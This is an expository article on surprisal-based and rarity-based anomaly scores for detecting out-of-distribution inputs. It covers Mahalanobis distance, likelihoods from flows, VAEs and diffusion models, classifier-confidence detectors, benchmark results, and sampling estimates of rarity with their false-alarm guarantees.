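# Surprisal-Based Anomaly Scores for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs, and the Guarantees They Allow

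## What a surprisal-based anomaly score measures

A surprisal-based anomaly score measures how unusual an input is under a probability model of familiar data. To compute it, one fits the model to familiar inputs, finds how probable the new input is under it, and then calculates the probability that the model would produce something at least as improbable. The score is the negative logarithm of this second probability. Security engineers use these scores to find intrusions in network traffic. In machine learning, the usual purpose is to decide whether to trust a deployed model's output on a particular input.

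Anomaly scores are needed because a trained model produces an output for any input. A classifier with 54 classes picks one of the 54 even for a photograph of something else. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, describes such a classifier from the BugID project. It sorted photographs of freshwater insects into 54 classes of interest to the US Environmental Protection Agency, with about 90% accuracy. But the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and a net dragged through a stream also collects small rocks, leaves and trash. In 2011, the system was wrong about 20% of the time when distinguishing new classes from the 54, even at the setting that balanced missing new classes against wrongly flagging known ones. Dietterich concluded that nobody could use the classifier until this problem was addressed.

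### Odd inputs and shifted streams

The 90% accuracy describes performance on the reference distribution, the true distribution of the familiar inputs that the builders made and tested the system for. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution. *Out of distribution data*, a page in the documentation for the dataset-evaluation package DataEval, distinguishes inputs that are damaged (by sensor noise, say) from inputs that show a valid object of a class absent from training. The leaf in the insect tray is the second kind.

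Distribution shift is a change in the distribution that produces the inputs. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* lists changing seasons, degrading sensors and new target populations as causes, and treats shift as something to plan for in any system that will be in the field for a long time. A shift can occur without any unusual inputs. Suppose that 5% of a road camera's reference images show night scenes, and that in December the share rises to 40%. Each night image is still familiar, so a score computed on one image at a time may raise no alarm. Conversely, one leaf image among a thousand insect images is an OOD input but very weak evidence that the distribution has shifted.

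Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on where it came from, which a detector cannot observe. Dietterich defines an anomaly also by its origin, as a data point from a different process than the one that produced the normal data. Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, define it as an observation with unusually low probability under a model, which a detector can compute. The two definitions often pick out the same inputs, but they can disagree because a different process can produce ordinary values and the normal process occasionally produces a very improbable one.

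### From density to rarity

Let p be the model. For discrete inputs, such as words or port numbers, p(x) is the probability of x. For continuous inputs, every exact value has probability zero, so p(x) is a density. Multiplying it by the size of a small region around x gives approximately the probability that an input falls in that region.

The surprisal of x is −log p(x). With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, so an outcome with probability 1/8, such as three heads in a row from a fair coin, has a surprisal of 3 bits. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

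In a small example, Dietterich draws 100 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, fits a normal model to them, and computes a surprisal of 2.229 nats at the centre of the fitted model and 9.635 nats at the point (3, −2). The second surprisal is larger, but to judge whether it is unusually large, one has to know what surprisals the model usually produces.

Rarity supplies the missing context. It is the probability that a fresh draw X from the model has a surprisal at least as large as that of x, which amounts to the probability that X lands somewhere no denser than x. Statisticians will recognise a p-value. The rarity score puts it on a scale of bits:

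r(x) = −log₂ P(p(X) ≤ p(x)), with X drawn from p.

Dietterich's point has a rarity of about 0.0006, or about one draw in 1,650, and a rarity score of 10.7 bits. The centre of the distribution has rarity 1 and score 0, because no draw has a higher density than the centre.

Surprisal and rarity score can agree, differ a little or come apart completely:

| Model | Input | Surprisal (bits) | Rarity | Rarity score (bits) |
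|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes | the one with probability 1/6 | 2.58 | 1/6 | 2.58 |
| Three outcomes | the one with probability 1/3 | 1.58 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Three outcomes | the one with probability 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,024 equally likely outcomes | any | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Standard normal | the value 3 | 7.8 | 0.0027 | 8.5 |

The three-outcome model comes from *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (Bridges, Jamieson and Reed, 2017). The rarity of its middle outcome is the total probability of all outcomes no more probable than it, which is 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. For the standard normal, the values whose density is no higher than at 3 are those at or above 3 and those at or below −3, with a total probability of 0.0027. So for a normal model, rarity is the two-sided tail probability, and a cut-off on rarity is the same test as a cut-off on the z-score, the distance from the mean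 in standard deviations.

The row with 1,024 outcomes shows why surprisal alone is a poor way to detect anomalies. The observed outcome had a probability of about one in a thousand, but it wasn't odd, because every possible outcome was equally improbable. Ferragut, Laska and Bridges (2016) illustrate this in a patent, *Detection of anomalous events*, with a fixed surprisal threshold of 10 bits. If a variable has 100 equally likely values, the threshold flags none of them; if it has 2,000, the threshold flags them all. They instead judge an event by the probability of seeing one at least as rare.

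*Oddballness* (2024), which proposes a related measure for language models, makes this behaviour an axiom, so the most likely outcome has oddballness zero, however small its probability. Rarity violates another of the paper's axioms, which requires that a small change in the probabilities change the score only a little. If the 1,024 equal probabilities are altered slightly so that no two are the same, the rarity scores spread out from 0 bits for the most probable outcome to about 10 bits for the least, although the outcomes remain practically interchangeable. Fitted models seldom contain exact ties, so where a distribution is nearly flat, the score of an individual input may reflect little beyond estimation noise. The overall frequencies of the scores are still correct, with about one draw in 1,024 scoring 10 bits in this example.

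### Values in the gap between two modes

Many older tests flag values far from a centre. Rarity depends only on density, so it can give different results when the familiar data form separate clusters. Suppose the data come from an equal mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, one centred at −4 and the other at 4. The mean and median of the mixture are both 0, so a distance-based test would rank 0 as the least anomalous value. Yet hardly any draws fall near it. Its rarity is about 0.00007, giving a rarity score of nearly 14 bits.

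Hyndman and Frazier used this mixture in a simulation. They drew 990 values from it, planted 10 anomalies around 0, and repeated this 500 times with every method set to a level of 1%. Four variants of the surprisal approach found between 87% and 96% of the planted values, while flagging at most 0.3% of the rest. The local outlier factor, a standard method that compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, found 51%. Its performance depended heavily on the number of neighbours used. With 5 or 10, it found almost none, because the planted values were then each other's neighbours and looked like a small cluster. The Hampel identifier, which measures distance from the median, found none.

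The set-up favours surprisal in one respect, because the model had two components, as the true distribution did. A single normal curve fitted to the same data would have peaked in the gap between them. The result is convincing within that limit, and Hyndman and Frazier found the same pattern in real data. Among 2,097 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, their method flagged three that lasted 170 to 180 seconds and preceded waits of about an hour. Neither the durations nor the waits are extreme alone. But eruptions usually fall into two clusters, one of short eruptions followed by short waits and one of long eruptions followed by long waits, and these three fell between them.

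### Comparing scores across models

When a system uses separate models for different kinds of input, someone has to decide which alarms to look at first. Bridges and colleagues ran 2,492 detectors on simulated network traffic, two for each of 1,246 internal addresses. One detector in each pair modelled which of 2,048 ports a connection used, and the other modelled the balance of data sent and received, sorted into ten bins. Every port and balance bin started with a count of one, so each model initially treated all its outcomes as equally likely. Before any data arrived, each port had a surprisal of 11 bits and each balance bin had a surprisal of 3.3 bits, while the rarity scores were all 0.

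For continuous inputs, surprisal depends on the unit of measurement. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) gives the surprisal of a value from a normal distribution as the logarithm of √(2π)σ, where σ is the standard deviation, plus a multiple of the squared z-score. Switching from metres to millimetres multiplies σ by 1,000, which adds about 10 bits to every surprisal but leaves the z-score unchanged. The mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1,000 has a surprisal of 11.3 bits, more than the 7.8 bits of a three-sigma value under the standard normal. Surprisal is negative wherever the density exceeds 1.

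Rarity removes these differences because it ranks an input only against draws from its own model. Under any model, the chance that a draw has a rarity of one in a thousand or less is at most one in a thousand, which gives a bound on the number of false alarms. Changing units doesn't affect rarity, but a nonlinear change of representation can, because it stretches some regions more than others and can reorder the densities. Dietterich warns that density estimation makes sense only in a meaningful space, which raw pixels don't provide for images.

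Scores from two models are comparable only to the extent that each model fits its own stream. For example, *Dynamically Modelling Heterogeneous Higher-Order Interactions for Malicious Behavior Detection in Event Logs* (2021) scores each user and computer in an event by a p-value and averages the negative logarithms. It uses p-values because the sets of users and computers differ in size. It then standardises the average for each type of event, because the model predicts some types better than others.

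With only one model, converting surprisal to rarity hardly matters, because rarity never reverses the order that surprisal gives. *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events* (2026), a search for unusual particle collisions, scores events by raw surprisal and selects them by percentile, which is itself an estimate of rarity. With many models, the conversion matters because scores from different models need to be comparable. Goodall, Ragan and colleagues list comparable scores among the design requirements for *Situ*, a network monitor built on p-values. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's fact sheet, *Situ* handles 500 million traffic records a day at the laboratory's own security centre.

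### Where the idea and its names come from

The quantity predates its use in anomaly detection. Hyndman and Frazier credit it to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote about it in 1952, and the word "surprisal" to Myron Tribus's 1961 thermodynamics textbook. Statisticians call it the log score. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed estimating the density of a neural network's training inputs and treating new inputs as novel if their estimated density was low.

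Ferragut, Laska and Bridges (2012), in *A new, principled approach to anomaly detection*, argued that ad hoc scores made it nearly impossible to compare models systematically or control the number of alerts, and proposed a replacement. Their later patent gives the formula for the rarity score, and Bridges and colleagues extended the theory in 2017. Hyndman and Frazier developed the current statistical framework. They take surprisals from a working model but estimate the rarities from the surprisals of actual data, so the model has to rank the unusual inputs correctly but need not get their probabilities right.

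The terminology is inconsistent. In the patent and in Zohrevand and Glässer's survey *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* (2019), "bits of rarity" means surprisal, and the rarity score, which is also a rarity in bits, is called "bits of meta-rarity". word.site's *rarity* (2019) uses "rarity" for surprisal, and *Speed and Performance of Parserless and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods* (2023) uses "rarity score" for the average surprisal of a log message's terms. Wolfram's *AnomalyDetection* function calls rarity "RarerProbability". Hyndman and Frazier use "anomaly score" for the rarity itself, so low values are suspicious, whereas for Bridges and colleagues high anomaly scores are suspicious.

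Some of this confusion goes beyond terminology. Zohrevand and Glässer list p-values and bits of meta-rarity as separate methods, and object that p-values catch only extreme values outside the bulk of the data. That is true of tail areas measured outward from a centre, but not of the density-based p-value that Bridges and colleagues define. Meta-rarity is the logarithm of that density-based p-value.

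### False alarms and misses

A detector flags an input when its rarity score reaches a threshold. A false alarm is a flagged input that came from the reference distribution, and a miss is an unflagged input that came from elsewhere. The false-alarm rate is the share of reference inputs that the detector flags. The detection rate is the share of inputs from a given unfamiliar distribution that it flags. Statisticians call this rate power, and machine-learning researchers call it recall.

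Even a false-alarm rate of 0.001 means 1,000 false alarms an hour on a network with a million events an hour, as Ferragut and colleagues point out in their patent. A higher threshold reduces that number but lets more unfamiliar inputs through. For AI safety, Dietterich prefers to fix the detection rate at 95% and measure how many false alarms result, which treats missed detections as the error to control.

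Working out the detection rate requires knowing the distribution of the unfamiliar inputs, which the false-alarm rate doesn't depend on. If the standard normal is both the model and the reference distribution, and the detector flags every value at least 3 away from zero, the false-alarm rate is 0.27%. The detection rate is 84% if the unfamiliar inputs come from a normal distribution centred at 4 with standard deviation 1, and 2.3% if the centre is at 1 instead. If they cluster tightly around zero, the detector will practically never flag one. Rarity is calculated from the model and the input, without using the unfamiliar distribution.

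For the same reason, a rarity of 0.0027 does not mean a 99.73% chance that the input is unfamiliar. Suppose one input in a thousand comes from the distribution centred at 4. Out of a million inputs, the detector flags about 840 of the 1,000 unfamiliar ones and about 2,700 familiar ones, so roughly three in four alarms are false.

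## Choosing a model and computing the surprisal of an input

Before computing an input's surprisal, one must choose what the model p is a distribution over. For a system that classifies photographs, p could describe the raw pixels, the features a neural network computes from them, or the labels that go with a given photograph. The same photograph can be improbable under one of these models and ordinary under another.

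A density over raw inputs reflects all the differences between them, including those irrelevant to detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has learned the frequencies of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common, and so are the breeds within each species, a dog breed has a probability of 1/2,000 and a cat breed 1/20. Every dog's surprisal is then 6.6 bits higher than every cat's. Converting to rarity scores shrinks the gap to 1 bit, but dogs still score as more anomalous than cats, which doesn't help to detect an unfamiliar animal such as a horse. Li and colleagues recommend modelling a coarser description of the input that ideally keeps only the attributes that separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

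Learned features are the usual attempt at such a description. They are the numbers, typically a few hundred to a few thousand, that a trained network computes just before its final output. A density over 512 features is also much easier to fit than one over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image. But no density over features can recover information the network has discarded, so if a pebble and a beetle produce the same features, they get the same surprisal.

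### The Mahalanobis distance as a Gaussian surprisal

The simplest density for features is a normal (Gaussian) distribution, with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ estimated from familiar data. In d dimensions, its surprisal in nats is

−ln p(x) = ½ D(x)² + ½ ln det Σ + (d/2) ln 2π, where D(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

D(x) is the Mahalanobis distance, a multivariate z-score that measures distance from the mean relative to how much the data vary in each direction. The other two terms are the same for every input, so ranking inputs by Mahalanobis distance also ranks them by surprisal. If the Gaussian is correct, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, and an input's rarity is the probability that a chi-squared variable exceeds its D². In two dimensions that probability is e^(−D²/2). The point (3, −2) in Dietterich's example had a surprisal 7.406 nats above that of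 the centre, so its rarity is e^(−7.406), or about 0.0006.

For classifiers, the standard version fits one mean per class and a single shared covariance, and scores an input by its distance to the nearest class mean. Up to constants, this score is the surprisal under the closest Gaussian. The surprisal under the full mixture of K equally weighted classes is higher by at most ln K. If every input is much closer to one class than to the rest, the difference is always almost exactly ln K, so the ranking hardly changes. If each class has its own covariance, the term ½ ln det Σ differs between classes, so the score must include it.

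Inverting the estimated covariance Σ magnifies errors in directions where the data hardly vary. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) limits this with shrinkage, a standard technique that blends Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix.

Scores of this family remain among the strongest available. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 photographs that were mistakenly included in the validation set of ImageNet-1k, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, but show no objects from those classes. It tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers, and a variant of the Mahalanobis distance came first on six. But with the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar photographs, even the best combination of detector and classifier missed 64.4% of the unfamiliar ones.

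### Modelling outputs given inputs

A model of outputs given inputs, p(y | x), yields the conditional surprisal −log p(y | x). This score takes context into account, so a death rate that is normal at age 85 can be anomalous at age 10. Hyndman and Frazier give a regression example in which an outcome Z follows a normal distribution around the line β₀ + β₁X, so the surprisal grows with the square of the gap between Z and the line. They point out that the surprisal can be large because Z is extreme, because X is atypical, or because two ordinary values don't go together. For example, if X ranges from 0 to 10 and Z is usually within a unit or two of 2X, the pair X = 5, Z = 16 is a clear anomaly, although neither value is unusual on its own.

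They found a real case in cricket, where a batter who is not dismissed during an innings is recorded as "not out". They modelled the number of not outs given the number of innings played. The English player Jimmy Anderson had the largest surprisal, with 114 not outs in 265 innings where the model expected about 39. This is partly because the model left out batting position. Anderson batted last or nearly last, and such batters are often still in when the team's innings ends. The players with the largest surprisals all batted in these positions. A large conditional surprisal may therefore point to a missing variable rather than an odd case.

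A conditional model can also miss unfamiliar inputs, because the surprisal it assigns doesn't depend on the probability of the input. In the made-up example, X = 100 with Z = 200 lies exactly on the line and gets the lowest possible surprisal, although X is ten times larger than anything in the data. Computing −log p(y | x) also requires the true output, which a deployed classifier doesn't have.

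### How each kind of model gives log p(x)

An autoregressive model, such as a language model, predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, so the text's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. If three tokens have conditional probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the text has a surprisal of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. The calculation is exact. The image model PixelCNN does the same with pixels. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, report that its surprisal averages 3.57 bits per value on test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Each image has 3,072 values, so the average surprisal of an image is about 11,000 bits.

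Normalizing flows are exact too. A flow is an invertible function f that turns an input x into a point z with a known density, usually a standard normal. Because f stretches some regions and compresses others, the density needs a correction for volume:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

For example, if f halves every number, the inputs are twice as spread out as the z values, so their density at 0 is 0.20 instead of the standard normal's 0.40.

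Some flows replace the single function with a continuous motion that carries x to z. The log-density then changes along the path at a rate that depends on the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of a d × d matrix J. Computing the trace exactly takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, so most implementations use Hutchinson's estimator, which draws a random vector ε of +1s and −1s and computes εᵀJε. This adds up all the entries of J, with the diagonal entries unchanged and the others given random signs, so that the others cancel out on average. As *Generative Models* (2026) notes, the estimate of log p(x) is unbiased. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) uses just two random vectors in all its experiments.

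A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data in small steps. Its training objective gives an upper bound on the surprisal. The trained network also defines a continuous flow, the probability-flow ODE, which can be used to compute log p(x) as above. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) describes this likelihood, which papers often call exact, as typically only approximate, because both the network and the numerical solution are approximations. Smaller solver steps reduce the numerical error but not the error from a badly trained network.

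A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an input in two steps. It draws a short vector z, the latent, from a simple distribution p(z), and then draws x from a distribution p(x | z) that a decoder network computes from z. The density p(x) is the average of p(x | z) over all latents. This integral is intractable in high dimensions, so we have to use a bound or an estimate instead.

### Estimating a density from latent draws

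The obvious estimate is to draw latents from p(z) and average p(x | z). But nearly every random latent decodes to some other image, which makes p(x | z) practically zero. Importance sampling concentrates on latents that could have produced x. A VAE has an encoder network for this purpose, which turns x into a distribution q(z | x) over plausible latents. With K latents z₁, …, z_K drawn from q(z | x), the estimate is

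p̂(x) = (1/K) Σₖ p(x | zₖ) p(zₖ) / q(zₖ | x).

Dividing by q corrects for drawing some latents more often than others, so the average of p̂(x) over repeated draws is exactly p(x). *Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (2014) shows that if q(z | x) is the true distribution of latents given x, every term equals p(x) and a single draw is enough. If q matches that distribution less closely, the terms vary more, but p̂(x) remains unbiased.

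A detector needs the surprisal, though, and taking the logarithm does introduce bias. An estimate of half the true density makes the surprisal 1 bit too high. An estimate 50% above the true density, which would balance it in an average of densities, makes the surprisal only 0.58 bits too low. Jensen's inequality states this in general. Because −log is a convex function,

E[−log p̂(x)] ≥ −log E[p̂(x)] = −log p(x).

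Noise in the density estimate therefore raises the surprisal on average, even for an ordinary input. With K = 1, the left-hand side is the negative of the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which VAEs maximise in training.

The size of the error depends on how the individual terms vary. Suppose that each term is either a quarter or seven quarters of the true density, with equal probability ("mild noise"). Or suppose that 99% of terms are a tenth of the true density and 1% are 90.1 times the true density ("skewed noise"). Both cases average out to the true density, but the surprisal is too high by these amounts on average:

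| Draws (K) | Mild noise (bits) | Skewed noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 2.70 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.06 |

*Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) proves that the average error never increases with K, and that it approaches zero as K grows if the terms are bounded. For large K, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K, a rate that *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) also gives for its own estimator of this kind. The skewed column shows how many draws it can take to reach that rate. Even with 100 draws, there is a 37% chance that none of them produces one of the rare large terms, in which case the estimated surprisal is 3.3 bits too high. *A Tutorial on VAEs* (2020) warns that a poor encoder may require prohibitively many samples.

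This error probably varies between inputs. An encoder trained on familiar data may match unfamiliar inputs poorly, which would inflate their surprisals and help detection, though not because p(x) is low. Xiao and colleagues turned this mismatch into a score by refitting the encoder to each test image and measuring how much the estimated log-likelihood improved. They evaluated the score by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one (guessing gives 0.5). For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on pictures of house numbers, refitting gave an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.193 for the likelihood.

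Familiar inputs that the encoder handles badly can become false alarms. The calibration set, the familiar inputs used to set the threshold, therefore needs the same number of draws per input as new inputs get. A system calibrated with 1,000 draws per input and deployed with 10 would tend to flag too many inputs.

Hutchinson's estimator is unbiased for log p(x), so its noise doesn't shift the average surprisal, but converting the estimate back to a density introduces a bias in the opposite direction. *Score-based Generative Modeling in Latent Space* (2021) describes this for a VAE with a diffusion model over its latents. Putting noisy estimates of log p(z) into the importance-sampling formula can make the log-likelihood too high, by an amount proportional to their variance. On handwritten digits, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.36 nats. If that noise were normal, the surprisal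 would be about 0.065 nats too low with many draws.

### What a classifier's confidence and features measure

Many detectors reuse a classifier instead of fitting a generative model. The simplest uses the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any label. The negative logarithm of that probability is a conditional surprisal, with the predicted label in place of the unknown true label. Other detectors, such as those based on the Mahalanobis distance, measure how unusual the input's features are.

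Li and colleagues argue that neither approach measures whether an input is unfamiliar. Low confidence means that no label scores well above the rest. Unusual features mean that the input is unusual in some respect that helped to separate the training classes, but a classifier of cars and trucks doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a dog from either. A small network they trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks. Another network, trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

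Low confidence can also be appropriate for a familiar input, such as a photograph of several objects that fits several labels. Confidence-based scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 ImageNet models and three sets of unfamiliar images, a score based on the highest class probability missed an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

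Li and colleagues tested whether the features or the scores were at fault by training a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which a real detector could not do. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier's error was more than 5% on a difficult set of unfamiliar classes. A nonlinear detector might separate features that a linear one can't, so they go too far in calling this error irreducible. They also found that keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 percentage points of AUROC on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so nobody can choose them without knowing which unfamiliar inputs will appear.

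They extend the objection to densities. The probability that x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x), and a generative model supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar data come from a normal distribution centred at 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. Surprisal under the correct model gives an AUROC of 0.855. A wrong model centred far to the left achieves 0.921, because it assigns higher surprisal to larger values.

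The wrong model arguably does better only because the unfamiliar data lie on the right. If they were centred at −2, its AUROC would fall to 0.079, while the correct model would still have 0.855. Surprisal is a reasonable choice when one doesn't know where unfamiliar inputs will fall. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) makes this precise by assuming that unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly over the space. The ratio is then a constant divided by p(x), so no other score has a higher AUROC than surprisal. This is a strong assumption, and it depends on the coordinates, since a distribution that is uniform in one set generally isn't in another.

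Benchmark errors can explain some reported failures. Balachandran measured an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents and traced it to memos, which the benchmark included as unfamiliar inputs even though the network and the detector had both been fitted to them. Removing the memos and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.911. But in 19 clean settings, a classifier trained with labelled unfamiliar examples reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples closed the gap that Li and colleagues describe.

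### Densities from latent diffusion models

If surprisal does poorly because it is computed on raw pixels, a good density over features should do better. Järve and colleagues tested this by training a diffusion model on the 512 features of a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier. They computed log p(x) with the probability-flow ODE and compared the results with six leading detectors from the OpenOOD benchmark, all using the same classifier. They did this for CIFAR-10, the 100-class CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. "Near" unfamiliar images resemble the training data more than "far" ones do.

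| AUROC, near / far | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion density | 0.873 / 0.917 | 0.762 / 0.794 | 0.522 / 0.638 |
| Density of the flow's end point only | 0.894 / 0.925 | 0.759 / 0.781 | 0.591 / 0.711 |
| Gaussian without correlations | 0.692 / 0.754 | 0.705 / 0.672 | 0.709 / 0.772 |
| Best of the six other detectors | 0.906 / 0.935 | 0.811 / 0.829 | 0.837 / 0.939 |

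Järve and colleagues describe their densities as mostly comparable to the leading methods. This is fair for CIFAR-10 but overstates the results on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-200, the diffusion density was close to chance for near out-of-distribution images and did worse than a Gaussian. The Gaussian takes under a minute to fit on a laptop processor, while the diffusion model took nearly 19 hours to train on a graphics card. Järve and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model was too small or poorly tuned for 200 classes. The density of the flow's end point also did better than the full density on two of the three datasets. This is awkward for the theory, because the end-point density leaves out the volume correction and so isn't the density of the input.

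*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) reports more success at a larger scale, using the full 1,000-class ImageNet and 768 features from a vision transformer. Averaged over four sets of unfamiliar images, its diffusion density reached an AUROC of 0.952 without using class labels, compared with 0.929 for the best other label-free method. A version that also used the predicted class reached 0.964, compared with 0.960 for the Mahalanobis distance. At a 5% false-alarm rate, this version missed 17.1% of the unfamiliar images and the Mahalanobis distance missed 19.5%, so the diffusion model improved only slightly on a Gaussian.

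The density was fitted without labels, but the transformer had been trained on labelled images from ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection. One of the four unfamiliar sets, ImageNet-O, comes from that collection, so the network had probably learned to recognise some of the classes meant to be unfamiliar. With features from three older convolutional networks, the label-free density scored only 0.82 to 0.83, while the best competing method on each network scored between 0.88 and 0.91.

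The two groups reached different conclusions about whether a better density makes a better detector. Ding and colleagues trained many diffusion models on features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and found that the models that fit familiar data better also detected unfamiliar images better. Li and colleagues moved the covariance of the Gaussian mixture behind the Mahalanobis distance step by step towards the identity matrix, and found that detection improved as the fit got worse. The experiments used different features and degraded the models in different ways, so both results can be true, and a good fit to familiar data does not guarantee good detection.

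The choice of features had a much larger effect. Among the networks that Ding and colleagues tested without labels, all three detection methods scored between 0.92 and 0.93 with DINOv2, and between 0.64 and 0.67 with MAE.

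## Estimating rarity by sampling, and how many samples it takes

For a Gaussian, or for a model with few outcomes, one can calculate an input's rarity exactly. Ferragut and colleagues did this in their patent for firewall logs, with each machine assigned one of five roles. There are only 25 pairs of roles, and the rarest, traffic from the firewall to a workstation, scored 21.7 bits. For a flow, a diffusion model or a language model, the calculation would have to cover far too many inputs. But these models can generate inputs, so one can estimate rarity by counting:

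1. Draw n inputs from the model and compute the surprisal of each, by the same procedure as for the new input.
2. Sort the n surprisals.
3. Compute the new input's surprisal and count the draws whose surprisal is at least as large. Call these draws hits, and their number b.
4. Report (b + 1)/(n + 1) as the estimated rarity, and log₂((n + 1)/(b + 1)) as the score.

For example, 4 hits in 999 draws give an estimated rarity of 5/1,000 and a score of 7.6 bits.

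### Why the formula adds one

The more obvious estimate is b/n, which is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the true rarity. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) showed that it still tends to cause too many false alarms. Suppose that the model is correct and the new input is familiar. The input and the n draws are then n + 1 draws from one distribution, so the input is equally likely to have any rank by surprisal, from largest to smallest. Each value of b from 0 to n therefore has probability 1/(n + 1), and the probability of b hits or fewer is (b + 1)/(n + 1). Adding one to both b and n counts the input itself among the draws.

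With 1,000 draws and an alarm at an estimated rarity of 0.001, b/n raises the alarm for 0 or 1 hits. This happens for 2 in 1,001 familiar inputs, about twice the intended rate. A stricter threshold helps only up to a point, because an input with no hits gets an estimate of zero, which is below every threshold. Phipson and Smyth describe a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 draws each. About 30 genes will get a p-value of zero even if none has any effect, and no correction for the number of tests can remove them. Similarly, a million familiar network events would include about 1,000 with infinite rarity scores, all at the top of the analyst's list. An estimate of zero also implies that the model could never produce such an input, and a finite sample can't establish that.

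Discrete models produce ties, which step 3 counts as hits. With 1,024 equally likely outcomes, every draw is therefore a hit and every input correctly scores 0 bits. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) instead breaks ties at random, which makes the false-alarm rate exact rather than an upper bound. In this example, though, random tie-breaking would give some inputs high scores and others low scores for no reason. Counting ties as hits leads to fewer alarms, and the false-alarm guarantee holds for any number of draws. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets the proof as an exercise and provides two short lemmas on the binomial distribution for it.

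The guarantee is an average over inputs and draws, so it doesn't apply to any single input. Stoepker and Castro (2024), in *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values*, consider a true p-value of 0.06 and a test at the 5% level. With 1,000 draws, the estimate falls below 0.05 about 7.8% of the time. Across many familiar inputs, these errors are offset by inputs whose true rarity is just under the threshold but whose estimate is just over it. But a second run on the same input can give a different result, and an analyst who keeps rerunning the test until the result looks right loses the guarantee.

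### How far n draws can reach

An input with no hits gets the highest possible score, log₂(n + 1), which is about 10 bits with 1,000 draws. Inputs with true scores of 33 and 66 bits will almost certainly both get this score. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes the same limit for the probability that a language model produces a given token, where sampling cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰ if n is too small.

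Below the ceiling, precision depends on the number of hits. Let ρ be the true rarity. Each draw is a hit with probability ρ, so the estimate b/n has variance ρ(1 − ρ)/n. Dividing the standard deviation by ρ gives a relative error of about 1/√(nρ) when ρ is small. The expected number of hits is nρ, so the relative error is about 10% with 100 expected hits and 1% with 10,000. A small relative error ε changes the score by about ε/ln 2 bits, so a 10% error changes it by about 0.14 bits.

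This approximation fails when there are few hits. With one expected hit, there is a 37% chance of no hits, which happens to give the right score. There is also a 37% chance of one hit, which makes the score 1 bit too low, and a 26% chance of two or more, which makes it at least 1.6 bits too low. On average, the score is 0.8 bits too low. This error comes from adding one to the hit count, which lowers the score by only about 0.014 bits when there are 100 hits.

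A sample with no hits still gives an upper bound on the rarity. The chance of no hits in n draws is (1 − ρ)ⁿ, or about e^(−nρ), which falls to 5% when nρ is about 3. So after n draws without a hit, the 95% upper bound on the rarity is about 3/n. For 1,000 draws, that is 0.3%, or a score of at least 8.4 bits, although the estimator gives 10.

The same calculation gives the number of draws needed to exclude a rarity above 2⁻ᵏ with confidence 1 − δ. The chance of no hits at a rarity of 2⁻ᵏ has to be at most δ, which requires

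n ≈ ln(1/δ) × 2ᵏ.

Zero hits is the strongest evidence of a small rarity that a hit count can give, so no other method based on the count needs fewer draws. Each additional bit doubles the number of draws needed.

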